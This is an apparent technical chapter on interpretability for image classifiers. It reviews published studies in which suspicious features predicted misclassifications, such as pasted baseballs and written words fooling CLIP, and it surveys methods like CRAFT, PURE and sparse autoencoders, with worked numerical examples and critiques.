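One of their examples does resemble the false beak. They showed CLIP a picture with a red square and a green circle and used Grad-CAM to map its response to the words "a green square". The heat map covered both shapes, though neither was a green square. Interference could produce this, but so could a simpler failure. If CLIP detected green, red, circle and square correctly but did not encode which colour belonged to which shape, the picture would still match "a green square", even if the directions for all four features were at right angles to one another.

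## Published cases, from a suspicious feature to a predicted error

A trace works back from an error to a feature. Several research groups have instead started with a feature that looked suspicious, predicted which pictures it would cause a network to misclassify, and tested those pictures. Such a prediction can fail, so a successful one is better evidence than an explanation fitted to an error afterwards.

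### A map of a million activations

The best-known cases come from *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, by Shan Carter and co-authors. An activation atlas is a map of the combinations of channels that a layer commonly uses. Carter's team built one for InceptionV1 in five steps:

1. They ran a million training images through the network and kept one activation vector from each, at a random position away from the edges.
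2. An algorithm called UMAP arranged the vectors on a flat map, with similar vectors close together.
3. They drew a grid over the map and averaged the vectors in each cell.
4. For each average, they used feature visualization to generate a small picture, or icon, that produces a similar vector.
5. They estimated how much each activation contributed to every class, using activation times gradient. They averaged these estimates over the cell and labelled it with the class it supports most.

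An icon has to match the proportions of the average vector *v* as well as excite its channels strongly. The optimization therefore maximizes

(*h* · *v*) × (cosine similarity of *h* and *v*)ⁿ

where *h* is the activation vector that the icon produces. The cosine term lowers the score of icons that excite the right channels in the wrong proportions.

Each cell mixes many channels, so the atlas can't show whether any one channel is polysemantic. The atlas also depends on the grid size, because averaging over too large a cell can hide a feature.

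Carter's team looked for likely confusions by comparing pairs of classes. They kept the activations that contributed strongly to either class and arranged them from left to right by the difference between their attributions to the two classes. This difference is the attribution to the logit margin, so the features most likely to switch the network's prediction from one class to the other appear at the far left and right.

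### Locomotives, baseballs and noodles

When Carter's team compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver", the features for "snorkel" showed clear tubes, and those for "scuba diver" showed something round, shiny and metallic. The metallic feature also counted strongly towards "steam locomotive". The team concluded that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognize air tanks. If so, pasting a locomotive into a photograph of a snorkeller should push the network towards "scuba diver", and it did.

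Comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark" led to the prediction that adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale could make the network classify it as a shark. One feature that favoured "great white shark" seemed to respond both to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. In the last mixed layer, this feature also contributed to the classes for various balls, most strongly "baseball". When Carter's team pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified the image as "great white shark" if the baseball was small and as "baseball" if it was larger.

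One feature can produce both answers. Suppose that each step up in the baseball's size adds 6 to the logit for "baseball" and 2 to the logit for "great white shark", and covers up evidence worth 1 for "grey whale". With invented starting values, the logits are:

| | Grey whale | Great white shark | Baseball |
|---|---|---|---|
| No baseball | **10** | 9 | 2 |
| Small baseball | 9 | **11** | 8 |
| Large baseball | 8 | 13 | **14** |

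The feature supports "baseball" three times as strongly as "great white shark", but a whale already looks a lot like a shark, so "great white shark" needs much less added support to become the top prediction.

In the comparison of "frying pan" and "wok", something like noodles appeared on the wok side, with a strong attribution to "carbonara". Pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan pushed the network towards "wok", but the score for "frying pan" fell less than the scores for the original classes had fallen with the earlier patches. Carter's team explain the weaker effect by noting that the noodle icons were closer to the middle of the comparison.

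The article calls the locomotive and baseball detectors "multi-use" features, which "react to very different concepts that are nonetheless visually similar". This similarity makes them poor evidence for superposition, in which features can share dimensions without resembling each other. They may not even be polysemantic. A detector for round, shiny metal has a single meaning but would respond to both air tanks and locomotives. Recolouring the baseball's stitches would test this explanation for the baseball detector. If the network is responding to red beside white, a ball with blue stitches should do less to change the label from whale to shark.

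The noodle example can be explained without a shared feature. Carter's team suspect that the training set contained more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles. If so, the network detected the noodles correctly but had learned a spurious correlation between noodles and woks.

### How often the patches worked

The three pictures could have been lucky finds, so Carter's team ran a wider test. They took sets of ten patches, each set including the patch from the original example, and pasted them into 1,000 training images of the class they wanted to disrupt. The network switched to the predicted class in about 2 in 5 images. This rose to about 1 in 2 when the team chose the most effective corner and patch size for each image.

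The 2-in-5 figure is the fairer measure of the prediction because the higher figure counts an image as a success if any of several attempts works. Any patch can also cover evidence for the original class, so each patch was compared with one of random noise. Even with that control, a switch to the predicted class doesn't prove that the suspected feature caused it, because a pasted object changes many features at once.

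Carter's team are modest about the result. Not every pair of classes revealed such a patch, some icons led to patches that did little or nothing, and they tested only one network. Patches that a computer optimizes to fool a network work much more reliably, but these cases are interesting because people designed the patches from what they had seen in the atlas. Two in five is a good success rate for predicting one specific wrong class out of 999, even if a similar class like "great white shark" is a more likely mistake than most.

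### Errors predicted from a channel's description

Network Dissection gives each channel its single best label. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) extended the method to formulas that join labels with AND, OR and NOT. They studied the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognize scenes. For each channel, they marked the regions with the top 0.5% of activations and searched for the formula that overlapped with them best. The search added one label at a time, kept the ten best formulas at each step, and stopped at ten labels.

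One channel had the single label "bullring", with an overlap (IoU) of 0.05. A longer formula that included pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields raised the overlap to 0.17. Across all channels, the average overlap rose from 0.059 to 0.099. Some increase was certain, because a longer formula can only match or improve the best score. An overlap of 0.099 still leaves most of a channel's behaviour unexplained.

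Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 channels by hand and judged 31% of them polysemantic. Another 28 channels had formulas whose words seemed unrelated, but their images shared a pattern. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described a detector for vertical rails, which the data had no label for. Someone reading only the formulas would probably have counted these 28 as polysemantic too, for a total of about 53%.

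These channels feed almost directly into the class scores, so their final-layer weights show which classes they support. Mu and Andreas looked for channels whose description didn't belong with a class they supported, and edited pictures to exploit the mismatch:

| Edit | New answer | How far it held up |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the water in a swimming hole blue | Grotto | Worked in many of the networks they tried |
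| Paste an igloo into a corridor | Clean room | Quite reliable across sizes and positions, but not across networks |
| Paste a cradle into a street | Fire escape | Less reliable across sizes and positions |
| Paste washing machines onto a forest path | Viaduct | Some sizes and positions gave "aqueduct" instead |

Blue water removes evidence for "swimming hole", because one channel that strongly supports that class responds to water only when it isn't blue. A channel that supports "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos, so an igloo adds evidence for that class.

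To find out where these faults came from, Mu and Andreas tried some of the edited pictures on three other networks trained on the same scenes. They suggest that the water error reflects a bias in the training data, since several networks share it, and that the igloo error is specific to the one network. This is a reasonable first guess, but the transfer experiments by Stevinson and colleagues weaken it, since networks may also share an error because the same features overlap in each.

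The igloo example is the best candidate for a truly polysemantic channel, but igloos and clean rooms are both largely white, and the channel may be responding to that. The cradle example fits the vertical-rail detector, which would mean that the channel has one meaning and the network relies on it too heavily.

All four edits were demonstrated on chosen pictures, so they show that such errors are possible but not how common they are. The descriptions are also incomplete. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) point out in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that the method describes only a channel's highest activations. They propose dividing the activations into several ranges and describing each one, which could reveal a weaker second meaning.

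Mu and Andreas also found that the network was somewhat more accurate on images that activated well-described channels (a correlation of 0.31). This correlation does not establish that entangled channels cause errors. A channel can have a poor description just because the data lack a label for what it detects, and an unusual scene might both activate such channels and be hard to classify.

People can also write the descriptions. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) showed online annotators images that strongly activated one feature and asked what the images had in common. The images came from two classes, because images from a single class would share many things unrelated to the feature. Annotators also judged whether the common pattern was part of the object or its surroundings.

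Two of the patterns that Wong and colleagues assigned to the surroundings were a chain-link fence, for "ballplayer", and water, for "snorkel". When they edited a fence or water into pictures of other things, the network's answer changed to "ballplayer" or "snorkel" as predicted. The edits worked consistently in a network with a simplified final layer, and in some cases in the ordinary network. Both errors come from clear spurious correlations, because the network correctly detects a fence that is in the picture but treats it as evidence for "ballplayer".

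### Written words that mislead CLIP

CLIP learned from internet images, many of which contain text. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied channels near the end of CLIP's image network. Many responded to a subject whether it was photographed, drawn or written as a word. One channel responded to Spider-Man in costume, to comic-book drawings of him, and to the word "spider".

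This suggests that a written word could stand in for the object. According to OpenAI, which developed CLIP, the model's channel 1330 responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". Exciting this channel with dollar signs made CLIP classify a picture of a dog as a piggy bank. In another test, the researchers wrote "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that CLIP then gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. A handwritten note also made CLIP classify an apple as an iPod, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

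Looking inside the network was only part of what led to these attacks. According to the article's list of contributions, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read, and proposed the attacks after the discovery that it used text to classify images. Someone who knew only about that discovery could have predicted the iPod error. The dollar signs are better evidence for the value of studying channels, because "$$$" doesn't spell "piggy bank", but the link between them is easy to see in channel 1330.

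Dollar signs and piggy banks both concern money, so it would be a stretch to call channel 1330 polysemantic. The article likens such channels to topic detectors. The network detects the topic correctly but errs by treating it as evidence for a particular object. This resembles a spurious correlation. The word "iPod" probably appears in many pictures of iPods, but it can also appear in a picture of a meerkat.

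Of 50 CLIP channels that the researchers checked, 76% had a single clear meaning, 18% were polysemantic and 6% made no sense to them. Some of the polysemantic channels had meanings with "suspicious links". One responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have little in common except the first few letters. The article calls these channels "conjoined" and offers several possible explanations. CLIP may have failed to distinguish the words early in training and never fully separated them, or it may still fail to distinguish them in some cases, such as very large lettering. The arrangement may also be an efficient way to pack in more concepts, as in superposition, or it may be a coincidence. A conjoined channel would make a cleaner test of entanglement than channel 1330, since a shared topic couldn't explain an error that led from "Philip" to the Philippines.

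### Errors in unedited photographs

All the cases so far involve pictures that someone edited to cause a mistake. To study ordinary mistakes, Wong and colleagues first made the final layer easier to read. In a ResNet-50, this layer combines 2,048 features for every class. They kept the features and trained a new final layer with a penalty on its weights, called the elastic net:

penalty = λ × [(1 − α) / 2 × sum of squared weights + α × sum of absolute weights]

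The sum of absolute weights pushes most weights to exactly zero, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. On ImageNet, the result was a sparse layer that used only about 20 to 30 features per class. It was nearly as accurate as the original, and its top features accounted for much more of its accuracy:

| Final layer | All features | Only the top 10 per class | All except the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
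| Original | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |

With the original layer, the network still classified more than half of the images correctly without the ten features most important to each class. A trace that lists only the top few channels may therefore omit much of what determined an ordinary network's answer.

With the sparse layer, setting a single feature to zero corrected over 30% of the misclassifications. Wong and colleagues then tested whether people could recognize what had activated that feature. Annotators saw a misclassified photograph and visualizations of two features, the top one for the predicted class and the top one for the correct class. They didn't know which classes these were. In control trials, a random feature replaced the one for the predicted class.

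| | Problem feature | Random feature |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators thought it matched the photograph | 70.7% | 16.6% |
| Annotators thought it was the better match of the two | 60.1% | 10.6% |

In one case, the predicted class had a feature for red tips. Wong and colleagues suggest correcting the error by adding training pictures of maracas without red tips.

This is the best evidence here on how natural errors arise, and it counts against interference as the main cause in this test. Interference makes a network detect something that isn't in the picture, but in about 70% of these errors people saw something in the picture that matched the visualization. The remaining 29% could include false detections, like the beak that the fur and wheel directions produced, or features that are hard to recognize from a visualization. A match can also be loose, since a photograph may share only a texture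 with the visualization.

Annotators also examined only errors that zeroing a single feature corrected. Interference from many small overlaps would rarely disappear that way, so the errors it causes would mostly be among the nearly 70% that a single feature couldn't correct. The figures describe only the sparse layer's mistakes. An ordinary final layer spreads its evidence over many more features, so removing one may well correct fewer of its errors.

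### Errors from missing features

A network can also fail because something is absent. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2021) introduced Barlow, a method that looks for features whose presence or absence is associated with a high error rate. It takes the features from a separate, adversarially trained network, because people find such features easier to recognize. For each class, it selects the 20 features that are most informative about whether the network will be wrong. It then builds a small decision tree that splits the images by whether a feature is above or below a threshold.

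Singla and colleagues applied it to a standard ResNet-50 and ImageNet's training images, which number about 1,300 per class. In these examples, errors were more common when the feature was weak or missing:

| Class | Missing feature | Rise in error rate (percentage points) | Kind of feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monastery | Greenery | 24.8 | Spurious |
| Syringe | Markings | 15.0 | Overemphasized |
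| Purse | Buckle | 10.9 | Overemphasized |
| Rhodesian ridgeback, a dog breed | Dog collar | 10.9 | Spurious |
| Maillot, a swimsuit | Water | 9.7 | Spurious |

An overemphasized feature is part of the object, but the network depends on it so much that it fails when the feature is missing. The table shows the rise in error rate relative to the class's average, which understates the difference between images where the feature is weak and those where it is strong. Purses had an error rate of 30.9% overall and 41.8% when the buckle feature was weak. Those weak-feature images contained 64% of the errors, so the error rate was only about 21% when the feature was strong, half the rate when it was weak.

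The ridgeback case differs because its images are grouped by the network's prediction. When the network predicted "Rhodesian ridgeback", it was wrong 31.8% of the time if the collar feature was weak and about 16% of the time if the feature was strong.

Missing features are easy to overlook in an ordinary trace. Like the wheel channel in the cat example, a buckle channel that doesn't respond contributes zero, so it never appears near the top of the list. The trace would show only the weaker evidence that decided the answer instead. Comparing the photograph with purses that the network classifies correctly is one way to find the missing buckle response. DeepLIFT could also reveal it if the reference image were a purse with a buckle.

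Singla and colleagues looked for groups of images that contained more than 20% of a class's errors and had an error rate more than 10 percentage points above the average. In most settings, they found at least one such group for about 60% or more of the 1,000 classes. The exception was the simplest tree with images grouped by predicted class, where they found one for only 21%.

Barlow doesn't trace errors through the network that made them, because the features it uses come from a different network. Singla and colleagues describe such features as attributes of the data and call their analysis correlational. Purses without a visible buckle may be harder to recognize for other reasons, such as being photographed from behind.

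Entanglement also came up in a study with 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft, who inspected features from a network that was also adversarially trained. Ten participants could describe the features in both of the groups they inspected. The other four could describe those in only one group, in some cases because a feature seemed to combine several things, such as sky and wires. One participant noticed that the network used the same features for zebra patterns and spatulas, and suggested giving it more than one feature for them. This suggests an entangled feature, but the study didn't test whether the sharing caused any mistakes.

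More recent work automates the search for suspicious components. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that maps each component of a network into the representation space of a model such as CLIP. Dreyer and colleagues report that it can find components tied to spurious correlations, and the training data behind them. They also used it to compare a melanoma classifier's reasoning with the ABCDE rule, a checklist doctors use for suspicious moles.

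Finding the training data can show where a bad association came from. But an audit like this only identifies suspicious features, and someone still has to show that one of them caused a particular photograph to be misclassified. Because CLIP responds similarly to an object and its written name, it could also make a channel that detects printed labels look like one that detects the objects.

### Which route each case supports

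Most of these cases fit one of the three routes to an error, but few of them fit only one:

| Case | Best-supported route | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotive and air tank; baseball and shark | Shared feature | It may have one meaning, such as round, shiny metal |
| Igloo and clean room | Shared channel | Both are largely white |
| Noodles and wok; fence and ballplayer; water and snorkel | Spurious correlation | The noodle explanation is a guess about the training data |
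| Blue water and grotto | Spurious correlation | Networks can also share overlaps |
| Written words and CLIP | Spurious correlation, through a feature with one broad meaning | The word and the object may count as two meanings |
| Greenery, water and dog collars in Barlow | Spurious correlation | The features come from another network |
| Buckles and syringe markings in Barlow | None of the three, since the network lacks evidence it relies on | Such pictures may be harder for other reasons |

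None of the published cases clearly supports interference, partly because researchers picked features that people could recognize and then added or removed something that visibly matched. Interference would falsely activate a feature in response to things that look nothing like what it detects, as when a dog and a bicycle together activate a beak detector. Finding such a case would require testing combinations of objects that have no effect on their own, and a person browsing icons or top images has little reason to try them.

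## Separating entangled features before tracing an error

A channel that responds to both cat faces and car fronts gets a single attribution that doesn't distinguish between them. Researchers have therefore tried to replace channels with units that each have one meaning, and to attribute the margin to those units.

Most of these methods describe a layer's activation vector as a sum:

activation vector = sum over units of [strength of the unit × direction of the unit] + remainder

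Activation times gradient carries over to the new units directly:

attribution to a unit = strength × (gradient of the margin · direction)

The dot means multiplying the gradient and the direction channel by channel and adding up the products. The remainder gets an attribution in the same way, and including it makes the total equal to that of the original channels. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the directions.

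### Groups of activations that occur together

Non-negative matrix factorization, which *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used to group activations, finds directions in a single photograph. In the layer mixed4c, the photograph's activations form a table with 196 rows, one for each position, and 512 columns, one for each channel. The method approximates this table *A* as the product of two smaller ones:

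*A* ≈ *U* × *W*ᵀ, with no negative numbers in *U* or *W*

Non-negative matrix factorization chooses *U* and *W* to minimize the sum of squared differences between the layer's activations and their reconstruction from the two matrices. Each column of *W* is a group of channels in fixed proportions, and *U* gives the strength of each group at each position. Groups can't cancel each other because no entries are negative, so they tend to match recognizable parts of the image.

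In the invented example of a cat misclassified as a car, the fur channel contributed −1.5 to the margin and the shared channel +2.0. If both respond in the same places, the factorization will put them in one group with an attribution of +0.5. This total shows that the cat's face as a whole pushed the network towards "car", but not that the fur channel pushed it away. The groups also apply to only one photograph, so there is no direct way to check whether the same group causes errors in others.

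*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) learns groups that apply to many images. It collects the images that a network assigns to one class, rightly or wrongly, cuts them into crops, averages each crop's activations over positions, and factorizes the averages. For a new image, it keeps the groups' directions fixed and finds the non-negative strengths that best reproduce the image's activations. If a group seems to mix several things, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where the group is strongest and factorizes their activations in an earlier layer.

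CRAFT measures a group's importance by multiplying all the strengths by random numbers between 0 and 1 and passing the result through the rest of the network:

total Sobol index of a group = average variance of the output when only that group varies / variance when all groups vary

Unlike a gradient, this index includes interactions between groups. In Fel and colleagues' test on more than 100,000 images, it ranked groups more accurately than a gradient-based score did. But a variance has no sign, so the index can't distinguish a group that pushed the margin up from one that held it down. Tracing an error therefore still requires the signed attribution rule.

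In one CRAFT example, a ResNet-50 misclassified an astronaut on the moon as a "shovel". CRAFT attributed this mainly to "dirt" and "ski pants", which people often wear to shovel snow. This looks like a spurious correlation, but "ski pants" may just be the closest available match for a spacesuit, because CRAFT derives its groups for "shovel" only from pictures that the network assigns to that class. The main warning of such a mismatch would be a large remainder, the part of the activations that the groups don't reconstruct.

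People found the groups fairly coherent. When they saw five crops, one of them from a different group, machine-learning experts picked out the odd one 70% of the time and other participants 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With groups that CRAFT had refined in an earlier layer, experts were right 75% of the time and other participants 67%, though the experts' gain could be due to chance.

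Fel and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people predict a network's answers on new images. One of the three tasks concerned a network's failures in telling two kinds of fox apart. Averaged over three sessions, participants' accuracy was:

| Task | No explanation | Grad-CAM | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a biased network | 61.6% | 82.5% | 94.5% |
| Kinds of leaves | 75.2% | 82.6% | 86.1% |
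| Kit fox or red fox, with failures | 59.9% | 53.7% | 52.2% |

CRAFT helped people a lot in spotting a bias, but they did better on the failure cases with no explanation than with CRAFT. None of the other methods clearly beat having no explanation on those cases either. Coherent groups therefore don't guarantee a useful explanation of an error.

### Directions from labelled examples

An investigator who already suspects a feature, such as headlights, can look for its direction with labelled pictures. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method, which Been Kim and co-workers developed. A linear classifier is trained to separate the network's activations on headlight pictures from its activations on random pictures. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

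The usual score for such a vector is the directional derivative, gradient · direction, which measures how quickly a class score rises as the activations move in that direction. It leaves out how strongly the direction is present in the image, so a headlight direction could have a high derivative for "car" in a photograph without headlights, even though it contributes nothing there, like the wheel channel in the cat example.

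Measuring each feature's strength separately can introduce interference into the trace. Suppose the directions for cat faces and car fronts overlap by 0.6, and a photograph activates only the cat direction, at strength 1. Measuring how far the activations extend along the car direction gives a false strength of 0.6. Fitting both strengths together, as CRAFT does, gives the correct values of 1 and 0, but this requires knowing both directions.

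Concept activation vectors also can't reveal a meaning that nobody thought to collect pictures of. Fel and colleagues add that the derivative becomes noisier further from the output.

### Splitting a channel by what drives it

Other methods start from a channel and divide the things it responds to. O'Mahony and colleagues took the 100 images that most activated a channel of InceptionV3, a successor to InceptionV1, and grouped them by the whole layer's activations. They averaged the activation vectors in each group and scaled the result to length 1 to get a new direction. Channel 35, for example, split into one direction for apples and another for sports fields.

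Eight people tested directions from the first eight channels. They always identified the image that didn't belong and agreed with the proposed labels 97% of the time. The number of directions depends on a threshold the investigator sets. One channel had separate directions for scuba divers and for other underwater scenes at one threshold but a single direction at another.

The drawback of grouping images by the whole layer's activations is that these also reflect things in the image that the channel ignores. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) instead grouped images by what activated the channel. For each of the 100 images that activated it most, they used activation times gradient to list how much each channel in the preceding layer contributed. A clustering algorithm then sorted these lists into groups, each of which they call a "virtual" neuron. A new image belongs to the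 virtual neuron whose average list is closest to its own.

In several ResNets, PURE produced groups of images that were more uniform, as measured with CLIP, than groups based on activations. It did nearly as well as clustering the cropped images with DINOv2, a separate vision model. In one case, it separated a channel's images into lipsticks and boars. Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP as a stand-in for human judgment and left correcting a network's mistakes to future work.

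In a trace, PURE assigns a channel's whole attribution to one virtual neuron, even if two meanings contributed. Its clustering algorithm also returns as many groups as the investigator requests, so it will split a channel that has only one meaning. *SPICE* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, ICML 2026) addresses the second problem by choosing the number of groups for each channel automatically. It works on both convolutional networks and transformers.

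Hesse and colleagues, who traced the channel for "digital clock" and "cauliflower", go further and build the separate channels into the network. Their method applies to a channel that matters for two classes but responds to them largely through different earlier channels. It replaces the channel with three new ones:

- The first keeps all the connections from earlier channels except those that mainly matter for the second class.
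- The second keeps all except those that mainly matter for the first class.
- The third keeps only the connections that don't clearly belong to either class.

The first two channels both include the connections in the third, so the network adds the first two and subtracts the third. This restores the original activation and leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

Hesse and colleagues split every channel of this kind in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50. On images of the first class, the first new channel averaged 114% of the original activation and the second averaged −9%. On images of the second class, they averaged −21% and 125%. The separation is clean, although the averages for the two classes add up to 105% and 104%, with a third channel near zero, and an exact split should give 100%.

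Suppose the shared channel in the cat example gets its activation of 2.5 from three earlier channels. Whiskers contribute 1.4 and mainly matter for cats, grilles contribute 0.3 and mainly matter for cars, and shiny round spots contribute 0.8 and matter for both. The shared channel's weight for "car" is 0.8 higher than its weight for "cat", so the split gives:

| New channel | Activation | Contribution to the margin |
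|---|---|---|
| Cat (whiskers and spots) | 2.2 | +1.76 |
| Car (grilles and spots) | 1.1 | +0.88 |
| Common part, subtracted (spots) | 0.8 | −0.64 |
| Total | 2.5 | +2.00 |

Whiskers account for 1.12 of the total contribution of 2.0, and grilles for only 0.24, so the error began mainly in the final layer. Without the false response to a grille, the margin would fall from 0.5 to 0.26, and the network would still classify the image as a car.

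Now suppose that grilles contribute 1.4 and whiskers 0.3. The shared channel still has an attribution of +2.0, but without its response to grilles, the margin would be −0.62 and the network would output "cat", so the error began earlier.

Tracing the shared channel back one layer would give the same three contributions. Splitting the channel also sorts them into cat and car contributions, based on many other images, and creates channels that an investigator can visualize or remove separately. But it doesn't show that the entanglement caused the error, because both new channels inherit the old weight of 0.8.

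Hesse and colleagues' method handles two meanings at a time and relies on class labels, so it may not work as well in early layers. Hesse's group, O'Mahony's group and the PURE team all measured how well their new units separate images by meaning, but none tested whether the units help explain misclassified photographs.

### Sparse autoencoders

CRAFT uses far fewer groups than there are channels, so it can't list all the features of a layer in superposition. A sparse autoencoder can, at least in principle, because it learns more directions than the layer has dimensions. It takes an activation vector *x* and works in two steps:

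strengths *z* = ReLU(*W*ₑₙ꜀ × *x* + constant)

reconstruction *x̂* = sum over directions of [*z*ⱼ × direction *j*] + constant

Training minimizes the following loss over many activation vectors:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × sum of the strengths

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second pushes most strengths to zero so that each image uses only a few directions, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Some versions, called TopK, drop the second term and keep only the *k* largest strengths.

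The attribution rule is the one for any set of directions. With the sparse autoencoder's parts written out, the layer's total attribution is:

gradient · *x* = sum over directions of [*z*ⱼ × (gradient · direction *j*)] + gradient · constant + gradient · (*x* − *x̂*)

The last term is the attribution to what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. It can be large even if the reconstruction is good. In the original cat example, the activations for fur, wheels and the shared channel are (3.0, 0, 2.5), and the weight differences are (−0.5, 1.2, 0.8). Suppose an autoencoder has learned a "cat" direction of (0.8, 0, 0.6), uses it with a strength of 3.5, and has no constant:

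| | Fur | Wheel | Shared | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat direction × 3.5 | 2.8 | 0 | 2.1 | +0.28 |
| Remainder | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | +0.22 |
| Total | 3.0 | 0 | 2.5 | +0.50 |

The remainder makes up 1.3% of the activation vector's squared length but 44% of the margin. In a narrow misclassification, the margin is a small difference between large contributions, so a small reconstruction error can account for much of it. A trace that lists the top directions without the remainder may therefore leave out much of the cause.

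Autoencoders also have difficulty with interference, where they would be most useful. In the earlier example with five features in two dimensions, fur and a wheel together produced exactly the same activations as a beak with a strength of 0.618. An autoencoder that has learned all five directions can reconstruct these activations perfectly as fur plus wheel, with a penalty of 2λ, or as a beak, with a penalty of 0.618λ. The loss is lower for the beak, so a well-trained autoencoder would repeat the network's false detection, and the trace would appear to confirm it. Exact coincidences like this should be much rarer in a layer with hundreds of dimensions.

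Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, proved a related result for a simplified autoencoder without the penalty. In general, this autoencoder recovers the true features only if they are so sparse that two or more are almost never active at once. In one of their examples, three features share two dimensions, and the second and third point in opposite directions. True strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 come out as 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the weakest feature looks like the strongest and the third disappears. Cui and colleagues suggest reducing the problem by giving less weight in the loss to dimensions that mix more features.

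### Predicting errors from sparse features

In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) trained an autoencoder with 49,152 directions on CLIP's second-to-last layer and used how strongly each direction was active to predict whether CLIP's answer was wrong. For each image, they averaged each direction's strength over all tokens and passed the 300 largest averages to a small neural network. The network also predicted whether an error occurred on an ordinary image, a corrupted one or one altered by an attack. Finally, they trained the autoencoder and the network together on known failures.

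The table shows the predictor's AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen error a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing would give 50%.

| Input to the predictor | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 77.6% | 68.2% | 64.6% |
| Sparse features, without the final stage | 82.1% | 73.4% | 70.2% |
| Sparse features, with the final stage | 93.9% | 85.6% | 81.4% |

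Ma and colleagues conclude that separating the activations into sparse features is essential, but separation alone added only about 5 percentage points. Training the autoencoder on failures added another 11 or 12.

This training also made the directions match classes more closely. Ma and colleagues took the 5% of directions with the highest average activation and checked whether the ten images that most activated each one showed the same class-related concept. They did for 25.5% of the directions, compared with 18.6% for an ordinary autoencoder. Many of the others may still have a single meaning that isn't specific to one class, such as stripes.

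A direction can predict errors without explaining them. For example, a direction for blur could predict errors well because blurry pictures are harder to classify, even if it doesn't push CLIP towards any particular class. This is a real possibility because many of the errors came from images that Ma and colleagues had deliberately corrupted or attacked. The predictor also doesn't identify which wrong class CLIP chose, so it can't show what made that class's logit too high.

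Ma and colleagues looked at which directions were active during errors. Of the 1,000 directions most often active in correctly classified images, 703 were specific to a class and the rest were active across several. In misclassified ordinary images, the number specific to a class fell to 586. This doesn't show that entangled features caused the errors. A shared feature, like fur, can have its own direction with a single meaning, and an unclear picture will show fewer details specific to its class.

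They also corrected one error, in which CLIP had classified a truck as an automobile, by setting the strengths of directions associated with "automobile" to zero. But removing the evidence for an answer should make that answer less likely whether it is right or wrong. To learn something about the error, one would also have to know how often the same change makes correct answers wrong, and whether removing unrelated directions has a similar effect.

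### Whether the learned directions are the network's own

Most of the research that questions sparse autoencoders concerns language models. One concern is that the directions they learn depend on the training run. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. If tracing attributes an error to a direction that appears in only one run, that direction may be a quirk of the autoencoder. Cui and colleagues prove that the solution is unique when features are extremely sparse, but this gives little assurance about features that are often active together.

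Changing the number of directions in an autoencoder also changes which directions it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. They found that directions from a large autoencoder often break down into combinations of directions from a smaller one, so adding directions doesn't simply bring an autoencoder closer to a set of basic features. They also showed that autoencoders can miss features. These results also come from language models.

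For an image network, this could mean that a small autoencoder has a single direction for cat faces and a larger one has separate directions for tabbies, Siamese cats and kittens. The same contribution to the margin might then be at the top of the small autoencoder's list and spread over several lower entries in the larger one's. Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for a different method or choosing a size that suits the task. Choosing a size is reasonable for a trace, as long as the conclusion doesn't change with the size.

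A more basic objection is that the usual tests don't show whether an autoencoder has found real features. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features active far more often than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although their reconstructions accounted for 71% of the variation. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The designs mostly found the common features, which is a problem for tracing errors on unusual pictures.

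They then compared trained autoencoders with partly random ones on language models. In the best-known result, automatic descriptions of features scored 0.87 for a random baseline and 0.90 for a trained autoencoder. The table gives other scores for one design on one layer of Gemma 2. "Finding a concept" is the accuracy of identifying a concept from one direction, where guessing gives 0.5, and "editing" measures how cleanly changing the features alters one fact.

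| Autoencoder | Variation reconstructed | Finding a concept | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues compare a trained autoencoder, which scores 0.72 both for finding a concept and for editing, with baselines that score 0.69 for finding and 0.73 for editing. Those two scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline in the comparison matches the trained autoencoder on everything.

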